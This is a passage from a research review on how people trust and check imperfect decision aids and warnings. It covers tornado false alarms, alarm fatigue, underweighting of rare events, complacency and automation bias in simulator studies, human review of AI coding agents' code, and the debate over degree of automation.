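*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports 804 telephone interviews about what people had done during 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010. Interviewers called households in the affected county within weeks of each event. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports the cry-wolf effect. However, the county's ratio did not predict how frequent people thought false alarms were. This is puzzling if false alarms reduce compliance by lowering trust, because people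 should then have noticed them. Residents may learn from their neighbours to ignore warnings without tracking false alarms themselves, or the ratio may reflect some other difference between counties. The response rate was only 11%, and the sample had too many women, white people and people over 65.

Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States in 2016. About 87% of tornado warnings in the respondents' counties over the previous five years had been false, but respondents who were asked to estimate the figure put it at 39% on average. Their estimates did not correlate with the actual rate, and the actual rate did not predict whether they reported taking protective action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting, with the odds rising by about 1% for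 each additional percentage point in their estimate.

That last result would be odd if false alarms destroyed trust. But people who thought warnings more accurate were also more likely to act, and people's opinions about accuracy and about false alarms were nearly unrelated. Perhaps people who pay attention to the weather both notice false alarms and take shelter. Respondents reported feeling much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger. Most (58%) agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, though 44% agreed that it would make them more critical of those warnings. People may overstate how sensibly they behave.

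The counties had received only about 13 tornado warnings each in those five years. With so few warnings, much of the difference between counties' ratios is due to chance, and a resident can hardly learn whether 75% or 90% of the warnings are false. The survey therefore shows that people do not track the local ratio, but it is less informative about what would happen if everyone's warnings became much more or much less accurate.

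Other studies of weather warnings also disagree. According to Lim and colleagues, Jauernic and van den Broeke found in 2017 that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, whereas Lim's team found the opposite. LeClerc and Joslyn found that lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly affect compliance with winter weather warnings.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft were on course to come too close, and found that 47% of the alerts were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to respond late or fail to respond to true ones, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

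These records of real behaviour are more convincing than survey answers. But the controllers were already watching the traffic on radar and had often seen the conflict before the alert, so they could doubt the alert without much risk. A user with no independent view of the danger, like a pilot in cloud who receives a collision advisory, has to rely on the warning to decide what to do.

The evidence for harm is clearest where alarms are very frequent. Alarm fatigue occurs when busy workers hear so many alarms, many of them false or trivial, that they stop noticing them or respond badly. The US Food and Drug Administration counted 566 deaths from ignored alarms between 2005 and 2008. In 2009 two trains collided in Washington, D.C., after a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stationary train. The control system generated about 8,000 alerts a week about faulty circuits, and the National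 Transportation Safety Board concluded that this volume would have desensitised the dispatchers.

Counts of deaths and accident reports start from cases in which someone ignored an alarm, so they can't show how often equally burdened staff respond in time. They also can't show whether the alarm was ignored because of distrust or overload. Eight thousand alerts a week is one every 76 seconds, day and night, and a dispatcher who believed every alert still could not have investigated them all. Restoring that dispatcher's trust would achieve little unless the number of alerts also fell.

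The conflicting results make more sense if the cry-wolf effect depends on these circumstances. A household that gets two or three tornado warnings a year can take shelter every time without much disruption, and a controller can quickly check an alert against the radar. A nurse or dispatcher with hundreds of alarms in a shift can neither act on every alarm nor check each one. This is mildly encouraging for rare emergencies, since an aid that seldom gives warnings has few chances to wear out its users' patience. But because the emergencies are rare, most warnings will be false, and an aid that checks for danger every few seconds can sound often even at a very low false alarm rate.

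### False alarms that users understand

Some needless alarms may increase trust. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish a false alarm, which seems random to the driver, from an unnecessary alarm, which has a visible cause that the driver does not consider dangerous. They tested 64 people in a driving simulator, 16 with each of three collision warning systems and 16 with none. One system was always accurate. The other two each gave 17 alarms, of which only 5 preceded a real hazard. In one, the 12 needless alarms coincided with minor events, such as a parking car straightening up. In the other, they came about 100 metres before or after such an event, so they seemed to have no cause.

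Both flawed systems were therefore right 29% of the time, but drivers rated their trust in the understandable one at 3.8 out of 5 and in the random one at 2.5. They braked at 82% of the understandable but unnecessary alarms and 35% of the random ones. Part of that difference in braking arises because a driver has some reason to slow down for a car moving about in a parking space, even without an alarm.

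The drivers' behaviour in the later hazards is better evidence, because all three systems then gave the same accurate warning. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including the group whose system had never been wrong. Drivers who had received random alarms slowed down less and swerved more.

Lees and Lee explain this through the bases of trust that Lee and See describe. Both systems performed equally badly, but an alarm with a visible cause lets the driver see how the system works and what sets it off. A random alarm tries the driver's patience without teaching anything. The system that was always accurate may have scored only 3.3 because it gave its drivers just five alarms to learn from, though the gap between 3.3 and 3.8 could easily be chance in groups this small.

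People make a similar distinction about tornadoes. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning issued without good cause. Respondents who gave the first definition tended to think false alarms were less common in their area, while those who gave the second tended to think they were more common, but the correlations were weak, about 0.15 in each direction. Some respondents also considered a tornado that changed course a near miss, though it might be recorded as a false alarm in official statistics. This could be one reason the public's estimates of the false alarm ratio are so low.

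There are two reasons for caution about the driving result. First, the type of warning system made no measurable difference to how drivers responded in the event most like an emergency, when a parked car suddenly pulled out in front of them at the end of the drive. One event per driver is too little to rule out an effect, but the benefit has so far appeared only in hazards that developed slowly enough for drivers to watch them. Second, a driver can see what set off the alarm, but a doctor who receives an alert from a sepsis model usually can't, unless the display gives reasons or shows how likely the alert is to be true. A false alert with a good cause may therefore look as random to her as the alarms that drivers learned to ignore.

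## How people weigh rare events they know only from experience

A doctor can learn from published test results or from her own shifts how often a sepsis alert is wrong. She might act differently depending on the source, even if both gave her the same figure. Psychologists call a choice based on stated probabilities a "decision from description" and a choice based on outcomes the person has experienced a "decision from experience". For decision aids, the difference matters most when the outcome is rare.

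### One gamble, learned in two ways

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), students in Israel chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth slightly more on average (3.2 points), but one time in five it pays nothing. Of the 25 students who read a description of the options, 9 chose the gamble. Another 25 saw two unmarked buttons for the same two options. Each click showed one outcome from that button's option, and students could click for free as often as they liked before choosing a button to play for money. In this group, 22 chose the gamble.

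The first group's choices fit prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. The second group chose as if the bad outcome were less likely than it was. Psychologists call this underweighting, and the difference between the groups the description-experience gap. Underweighting describes people's choices rather than their beliefs, so a person may underweight an event while knowing how likely it is.

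The same gap appears with rare gains. When students chose between a certain 3 points and a 10% chance of 32, 48% of those who had read a description of the options gambled, compared with 20% of those who had learned about them by clicking.

People who learn from experience tend to choose whatever usually turns out better, which can lead them to depend on an aid too much or too little. A doctor usually saves time by following an accurate diagnostic aid without checking it, so she will tend to follow it even for the rare patient it gets wrong. A household that shelters after a tornado warning usually wastes an hour, so it will tend to ignore later warnings. Underweighting rare events could contribute to misuse of the diagnostic aid and disuse of the tornado warnings.

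### Five remembered occasions

The leading explanation is that people base each decision on a small sample of past occasions. If an aid fails once in 20 uses, and its user recalls five past uses before deciding whether to check its output, the chance that all five were successes is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In those cases, the user decides as if the aid never failed. Otherwise, the user recalls at least one failure in the five and decides as if the aid failed at least 20% of the time.

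These samples are right on average, but the user must either check the aid or not. Suppose the aid fails once in 20 uses, a check takes one minute, and an undetected failure wastes 100 minutes. Checking saves an average of five minutes for each minute it takes, yet a user who recalls five uses will remember no failures, and so skip the check, 77% of the time. The user would have to recall 14 uses to have a better than even chance of remembering a failure. If the aid failed once in 1,000 uses, the user would have to recall 693, and a sample of five would contain no failures 99.5% of the time.

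Such a user may have experienced dozens of failures and still decide most of the time as if none had happened, whereas an ideal learner would draw on the whole record.

The students' clicks fit this account. They clicked a median of 15 times per problem, across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. The students also gave more weight to their most recent clicks, and a rare outcome is seldom among them. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

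People may use small samples partly because their memory is limited. Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, add that using small samples may also be sensible for someone who thinks outcomes follow patterns. That person might do well to consult only the few past occasions that resemble the present one. A static gamble has no patterns to find, but a decision aid's performance often varies with the situation.

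### Is it only bad luck in sampling?

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that the result needs no new psychological explanation. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a prize that comes up one time in ten. The students' data largely support this argument. Of the 19 who saw the 32-point prize less often than expected, only one chose that gamble, compared with four of the six who saw it at least as often as expected. Perhaps people weigh the frequencies they have seen as prospect theory predicts, but most have seen too few rare outcomes.

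The dispute affects which remedies will work. If users neglect an aid's rare errors only because they have seen too few of them, a representative record of its errors should correct their behaviour. Such a record won't be enough if users neglect even the errors they have seen.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested how people choose when the outcomes they have seen match the true odds. They first used a series of described choices to find, for each of 121 students, two gambles that the student liked about equally, one of which offered a large prize with a probability of 10% or 20%. Some students then chose again from a description. The others first emptied two virtual boxes of 100 balls each, one ball at a time, which showed them every outcome in exact proportion to its probability. They could keep a tally on paper, and most did. Even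 so, only 38% of them chose the gamble with the rarer prize, compared with 56% of those who read the description.

This is good evidence that unlucky samples are not the whole explanation, though the design has a weakness. The researchers matched the gambles using descriptions, so students who then learned by drawing balls may not have found the two equally attractive.

Barron and Ursino also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people made 400 choices each, keeping only the people who had seen the rare outcome about as often as expected. In four of six problems, their choices did not differ significantly from those of the full group. In the other two, they chose the option with the higher average payoff more often than the full group did, but still less than half the time.

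Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, found the gap less robust than others had assumed. They argue that it arises largely because people who learn from experience don't know which outcomes are possible. Their finding is little reassurance for decision aids, since a pilot who has never seen a collision warning fail may not know how it could. But their explanation suggests that telling users which failures are possible would help, even if nobody can say how often they occur.

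There is also evidence that people sometimes give rare events too much weight. According to *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*, people are more likely to imagine outcomes with extreme consequences when they weigh an action, which would also make such outcomes seem more frequent. Plonsky and colleagues acknowledge that people making a single choice after free sampling are sometimes more sensitive to rare extremes, but they find underweighting more typical of small, repeated decisions. People therefore probably underweight rare events during routine use of an aid, which is a series of small decisions, but this is less clear in an emergency, which involves a single large one.

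### Expecting a loss and gambling anyway

*The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) found that people can neglect a rare event in their choices yet overestimate its probability when asked. Twenty-four students chose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. The average loss was 3 points for both options, and after each round the students saw the outcome of both. In the last 50 rounds, they also estimated the chance that the 20-point loss would come up next.

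Their average estimate was 27%, although the loss had come up in only about 16% of the rounds they had seen. At 27% the gamble would cost 5.4 points on average, so they should have preferred the certain loss of 3. They gambled in 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students individually overestimated the loss while choosing as if it were rarer than it was. (Barron and Ursino report an experiment with the same design and figures, so it is probably the same data and not a replication.)

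Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same averages in larger groups but doubt that people were contradicting themselves. Most of their participants seemed to believe that losses followed a pattern. Their estimates of the chance of a loss dropped just after one occurred, then rose as rounds passed without another. Someone who thinks they can tell when a loss is due will gamble on most rounds and play safe on a few. For 83% of participants, the higher their estimate on a round, the less likely they were to gamble. Participants also remembered the large losses quite well. When asked at the end how many they had seen, they answered about 15 on average, and the true number was 18.

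This explanation seems more convincing because it accounts for how each person's answers changed from round to round. But either explanation is a problem for researchers who measure trust with questionnaires. A user who puts the chance that an aid will be wrong next time at 27% would seem wary to a researcher, yet might follow the aid almost every time without checking.

The timing of the question could matter too. Barron and Yechiam asked Israeli students to look back on a period of frequent suicide bombings. One group rated the risk of another attack lower on the day after a fatal attack than after a quiet day. Another group, asked about their own caution, reported being more careful on the day after a fatal attack. If users of decision aids respond similarly, a questionnaire given just after a failure could show trust rising while dependence falls.

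Such answers are still related to behavior. In another of Barron and Yechiam's experiments, with 40 students, those who gave higher estimates of the bad outcome gambled less (a correlation of −0.48). A questionnaire may therefore rank users roughly by how much they will depend on an aid, even if their scores do not show how often they will check it. Asking how many errors a user has seen may give a more accurate answer than asking about the next one. None of these experiments involved trust in an aid, but they are a good reason to observe what users do as well as ask them.

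### The detachable car radio

The nearest example outside the laboratory is a 2006 study of car radios in Israel by Yechiam, Erev and Barron, which Plonsky and colleagues recount. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars there paid extra for a radio with a detachable panel, which made theft less likely. After only two weeks, most of them had stopped detaching the panel.

The buyers had presumably heard about the risk of theft when they chose the radio, but afterwards they decided every night whether to remove the panel, and nearly every morning the radio was still there. They can hardly have learned in two weeks that theft was less likely than they had thought. If a radio with its panel left on had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen each night, fewer than 2% of drivers who never removed the panel would have lost one in that time. But they did learn that removing the panel is a nuisance,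 and some may have reasonably decided that it wasn't worth it, while others may just have forgotten.

The panel example is closer to checking an aid than to following a warning, because the driver had to make an effort every day to prevent a rare loss. Roth, Wänke and Erev study checking as such a decision in *Click or skip*. One of their examples is the consumer who skips the terms and conditions even when a quick look could save money. Plonsky and colleagues also cite research on workers who often leave off protective gear even when they overestimate the danger. These workers resemble the students who expected a loss and gambled anyway.

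One suggestion for getting people to use a safeguard against rare events is to make it worthwhile on ordinary days too. At one nursing home, more than three times as many employees used a contact-tracing app once it also saved them a little time each day, and they kept using it throughout the four weeks of observation. A diversion adviser that gives pilots useful weather information in normal flight might stay in use for the same reason. But good weather information could also lead pilots to trust its diversion advice too much in an emergency.

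### Warnings before and after safe experience

Users often learn about an aid's limits only after using it for some time. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, tested whether a warning still works at that point. Sixty-two people chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15 instead. Some participants read a warning of these odds before their first choice. The rest read it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true from the start.

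An ideal learner would have made the same choices after the warning whenever it came, because the warning gave the exact probability of a loss. Fifty choices without a loss are also almost no evidence against a 1 in 1,000 risk, since about 95% of people who pressed the risky button every time would see no loss in 50 rounds. Yet in the last 50 rounds, when everyone had read the warning, participants warned late chose the risky button 19% more often than those warned early. This difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and the researchers had excluded four people who lost the $15.

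The result could also have arisen because people who read the warning early pressed the risky button less and so saw fewer of its 13-cent payments. Barron and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 67 people and showed them after each choice what both buttons had paid. In the second half, people warned late chose the risky button 80% of the time and people warned early 53%. In a further version with 46 people, any $15 loss came only at the end, so the researchers did not have to exclude anyone. The rates were 71% for people warned late and 46% for people warned early. Both differences were statistically significant, which makes the marginal first result much more credible.

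In a fourth experiment, 60 people watched the outcomes of the first 50 rounds without choosing, then began to choose. The timing of the warning made no significant difference, and even people warned early chose the risky button 77% of the time. An early warning apparently protects people only if they are making their own choices while the warning is recent. A statistical analysis of the first three experiments supports this. Habit explained some of the effect, because people tended to repeat their earlier choices, but most of it came from people giving the early warning more weight.

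The risky button paid more on average, about 11.5 cents, so pressing it was not necessarily a mistake. Barron and colleagues therefore gave 50 other people a full description of both buttons and asked them to choose in advance for all 100 plays. They chose the risky button only about a quarter of the time. Early-warned participants in the first three experiments chose it about half the time, so they took more risk than this informed group but came closer to its choices than late-warned participants did.

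A similar pattern followed a 1995 American warning about cisapride, a stomach drug. Use fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among repeat users. But this is weaker evidence than the experiments, because patients who have taken a drug without harm may have good reason to think they tolerate it.

These results come from small gambles, so applying them to decision aids is an inference, but they suggest that users should hear about an aid's limits when they start making decisions with it. If a hospital explains the limits in a lecture and doctors then watch colleagues use the aid for a month before using it themselves, the explanation may lose much of its effect. A notice after a year of trouble-free use may have even less effect.

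However, the experiments are a poor guide to what the warning should be about. Participants who played safe gave up only 3 cents a round, whereas a pilot who ignores a correct collision advisory may die. A general early warning that the aid can be wrong might make the pilot hesitate over good advice. A better warning would name the situation in which the aid is weak, such as a same-day airspace closure missing from a diversion adviser's data.

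Some warnings have to come late, because engineers discover a fault after years of service or introduce one in a software update. Barron and colleagues suggest that a late warning may need to be more prominent or more thorough to overcome habit. They cite an interactive video about sexually transmitted diseases that stopped to ask its teenage viewers what they would do, and that reduced risky behaviour more than a book with the same information. The makers of a diagnostic aid could similarly announce a newly found weakness by giving doctors a few cases in which the aid is wrong and asking them to decide. Doctors would then experience a few of its failures, as they would in training.

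## How people check an aid that has not yet failed

A doctor who follows a diagnostic aid without looking at the scan herself saves a few minutes, and usually nothing goes wrong. She is complacent if she checks the aid less than its chance of error warrants. Judging that requires knowing how much time a check takes and how much harm it could prevent.

### When checking less is reasonable

Let e be the chance that the aid is wrong, s the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss that catching the error prevents, and k the cost of the check. A check is worth making when

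e × s × L > k.

If a check takes one minute and an error wastes 100, as in the earlier example, checking saves time overall when the aid is wrong more than once in 100 uses, provided that a check always reveals the error. Never checking is therefore the right choice for an aid that fails once in 1,000 uses, but complacent for one that fails once in 20.

Rare critical cases complicate the decision to check. Take again the aid that is right in 99% of routine cases but only 60% of critical ones, which make up one use in 1,000. Suppose a routine error wastes 20 minutes and a critical one does as much harm as losing 10,000 minutes. A one-minute check then saves an average of 0.2 minutes in a routine case and the equivalent of 4,000 in a critical one. A doctor who can recognise critical cases should check only those. If she can't, she should check every time, because a check saves about 4.2 minutes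 on average, nearly all of it from the critical cases.

She will learn the opposite from her own experience. If she never checks, she saves 1,000 minutes over 1,000 uses and loses about 200 to routine errors. About two doctors in three would get through those 1,000 uses without a critical failure, and would have every reason to think they had done well.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on what else the user has to do. A pilot verifying a diversion adviser's weather data is not talking to the cabin crew. Checking less when busy can be sensible, so an experiment that counts only the failures people missed can't prove that they checked too little.

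### Trust, bias and tiredness

Complacency is a behavior, so a doctor who trusts an aid completely is not complacent if she still checks it because her hospital requires her to.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information and judgement of it. It overlaps with complacency, which is the failure to check the aid's output adequately. A doctor who accepts an aid's diagnosis without looking at the scan may show both, but a doctor who studies the scan, sees that the diagnosis doesn't fit and accepts it anyway shows automation bias without complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that attention plays a central role in both. They report that both affect experts as well as novices, and that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the user's attention.

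People also get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them, with or without an aid. This loss of vigilance looks much like complacency, so experiments have to separate the two.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

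After about 20 minutes, people using an aid with a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people using an aid whose rate changed. Some of the constant rates were low, so a high detection rate can't fully explain the difference. The changing rate may have kept the other group alert. When monitoring was their only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently whether the aid's detection rate was constant or changing.

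People with the changeable routine had the same steering and fuel tasks and still caught more. This suggests that the others could have watched more closely. If so, they were complacent, unless the harm to their steering and fuel management would have outweighed the benefit of the extra watching.

*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) describes an experiment in which the automation missed a malfunction only once in a 30-minute session. Among people doing all three flight tasks, more noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The same decline appeared in a group doing a simple visual watching task, so ordinary loss of vigilance may account for it. People who only had to monitor the flight system did equally well early and late.

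People with all three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's single failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had manual control, which is a sign that tiredness was not the only cause.

### The surprise of a first failure

People who have never seen anything go wrong may also fail to notice when it does. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 25 studies in realistic cockpit simulators, in which pilots faced unexpected events such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. Pilots missed 48% of events that were the first surprise in an experiment and 29% of later ones.

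Pilots missed first events more often than later ones only when the events were outside the window (50% versus 23%). They missed 41% of events on the instruments, whether first or later. The data on first outside events included many studies with a display that draws pilots' eyes down into the cockpit, which probably exaggerates the effect of surprise. Most of these events were also hazards rather than failures of an aid. Still, the results give a reason to expect that users will handle an aid's first failure worse than its second.

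How badly people handle an aid's first failure depends on the kind of failure. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had people diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. An aid gave perfect advice for several trials, then unexpectedly gave wrong advice to one group and no advice to another. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

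While the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Wrong advice and missing advice both undid some of these gains, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People whose advice disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate, which the researchers attribute to complacency.

False alarms tend to harm people's use of warning systems more than misses do, so for both warning and diagnostic aids, the more harmful error is giving false information. A likely reason is that a person who expects a diagnosis and gets none knows they have to find the fault themselves, whereas a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one. An aid that recommends diversion airports may therefore be safer if it shows no recommendation when its data are incomplete. This does not apply to collision warnings, because users cannot tell a missed warning from the normal silence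 when there is no danger.

### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

A common view is that users grow steadily more complacent the longer an aid works well. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) similarly expected each correct diagnosis to raise trust and reduce checking. If skipped checks had no bad consequences, they expected users to skip more of them. They expected a failure to have the opposite effect.

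They tested this with 88 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid named the cause and, if the student confirmed it, carried out the repair. Before confirming, students could compare the diagnosis with tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could log what each student had looked at. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

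The users had spent about four hours learning the system, including how to diagnose faults without the aid, and had passed a test. The researchers told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always check its diagnosis before confirming it.

The aid gave half the students 5 correct diagnoses and the other half 20, then gave all of them a wrong one at the end of the session. Half of each group had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

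| Wrong diagnosis at the start? | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |
| Total | 6 of 44 (13.6%) | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail made far fewer commission errors. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.03), but an exact test on the same counts gives p = 0.049, so it might not have been significant if a few students had behaved differently.

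The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect on errors. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, those who had seen the longer run of correct diagnoses made fewer errors. With 44 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the longer run is from about 16 percentage points fewer errors to 12 points more, so the experiment could have missed a moderate increase.

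The logs show that, among students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had not seen a failure looked at 92.0% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, and those who had seen one looked at 97.4%. Neither group's checking changed significantly over the two hours, but their trust did. It rose over the first three half-hour blocks among students whose aid had not yet failed. After an early failure, it dropped sharply and recovered slowly.

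This is evidence against the idea that users grow steadily more complacent, at least over 20 diagnoses. Whether students had seen the aid fail mattered more than how many correct diagnoses it had given them. Among students who had not seen it fail, more than a quarter of those who had received only five correct diagnoses followed the wrong one, so whatever made them vulnerable was present almost from the start.

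However, two hours in a laboratory is very short compared with an airline career, and checking could still decline slowly over years. The students also knew they were in an experiment and had clear orders to check everything. A hospital doctor who is not in an experiment and has no such orders may lose the habit sooner.

Checking less can also be an improvement. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) republishes this experiment together with an earlier one on 56 students. In the earlier experiment, students gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, but kept checking just over 90% of the essential ones. They had learned which checks they could drop without making their diagnoses worse. However, they checked the most complex faults less thoroughly, because verifying those required intervening in the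 system as well as reading its instruments.

### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had looked at and what information it had shown. From the answers and logs, the researchers identified three ways students came to make a commission error.

Six of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not looked at everything they needed to verify it. Four others had looked at every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low, and one could not recall a critical relation between two readings he had opened. The last student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

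The four students who looked at the readings without taking them in are the most troubling, because anyone watching would have thought they were doing their job. They may instead have taken in the readings and then misremembered them to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. But poor memory in general is an unlikely explanation, because only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error could not recall all the readings they had checked.

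The earlier experiment supports the idea that students weren't paying attention. Eighteen students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had looked at everything they needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading when the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer than on any other fault, and seem to have clicked through the readings out of habit.

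In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, a check of this kind has the full cost k but an s close to zero. A rule requiring doctors to open every scan before accepting a diagnosis would produce a log showing that they had done so, but could still leave some errors in place. The number of checks a user makes is therefore a poor measure of how well they guard against the aid's errors.

### Overseeing AI agents

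Similar problems arise with AI coding agents, which write and edit programs on their own but leave a person to decide whether to accept the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic test, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it had a defect that the test did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

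Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 misses, they still rated their confidence that the code met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked beyond the required test, but in 23 cases the check was too general to be much use, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. One silent defect left refunds out of the total of a member's charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should be zero, but no number of examples without refunds would have. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in 5 of those they failed to recognise what it meant, rather like the students who looked at the nitrogen flow.

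A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjustment for task difficulty.

This finding is weak evidence, because only twelve people contributed to the first figure and six to the second. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, and about the same share of those that came after it. If their caution had merely worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The 39% is an imperfect baseline, since everyone in the second round had already met a visible failure in the first. But the 9% is probably partly due to chance, and Dissanayake and colleagues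 call the finding suggestive.

Learning about failures may have a longer-lasting effect. In the second round, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed, they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They did not make additional checks more often, but their checks appeared better aimed and they recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone did the second round after the first.

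The spacecraft students, by contrast, kept up nearly complete checks for 20 diagnoses after a single failure. The tasks may explain the difference. The students knew which readings to open for each fault and could do so by habit, while the programmers had to work out afresh what might be wrong with each piece of code. A doctor who suspects her aid has missed a rare disease is more like the programmers, because she has to think of the disease before she can look for it.

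### Does more automation make failures worse?

Designers can choose how much of the work an aid does. It might only name a fault, recommend a response as well, or carry out that response once the user agrees. Human factors researchers call this the degree of automation, and they disagree about whether a higher degree makes failures more harmful.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 studies and found that higher degrees of automation improved performance and reduced workload in routine use, but worsened performance when the automation failed. More automation also reduced users' situation awareness, their grasp of what the system was doing at that moment. Wickens and his colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

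Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that more automation makes professionals doing complex work worse at responding to failures. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned whether the model behind this claim predicts enough to be useful to designers. They then tested it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight crews of expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power simulator used a computerised system for working through test procedures, with varying degrees of automation. More automation did not impair their response when a valve failed to close, and it improved their situation awareness on the researchers' measure.

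Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve had failed but the aid was still correct, so it is hardly surprising that more help from it did no harm. They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important rather than what the readings were, and pointed out that the operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. The study did not measure routine performance, and eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.

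The objection about the valve matters most for decision aids. The result is useful because it shows that a highly automated aid need not leave experts helpless in a realistic emergency such as a stuck valve. But it does not show what they would do if the aid indicated that the valve was shut. The crews also met a stuck valve in every scenario, so it is unlikely to have surprised them after the first.

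Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that researchers have been unclear about what counts as an automation failure. They use three aviation safety events to challenge overly narrow definitions. They are right that the boundary is hard to draw. If a faulty sensor feeds false data to a diversion adviser, the crew gets bad advice even though the adviser's software works perfectly.

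Defenders of the lumberjack effect have more evidence than its critics, but most of it comes from laboratories. They also cite aviation accident reports, which often mention lost awareness among professional crews. But these reports leave out the flights on which automation prevented an accident, so they can't show whether a higher degree of automation is worse overall. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

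Experiments in which an aid gives wrong advice have produced mixed results too. Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also recommended actions and one that carried them out. Students followed the first wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three. Manzey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse if it recommended a response than if it only identified where the ice was. A hospital may therefore reduce the harm from a wrong diagnosis by having its aid name a disease without recommending a treatment, but it shouldn't count on its doctors to notice the error.

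## Whether trust from routine use carries over to an emergency

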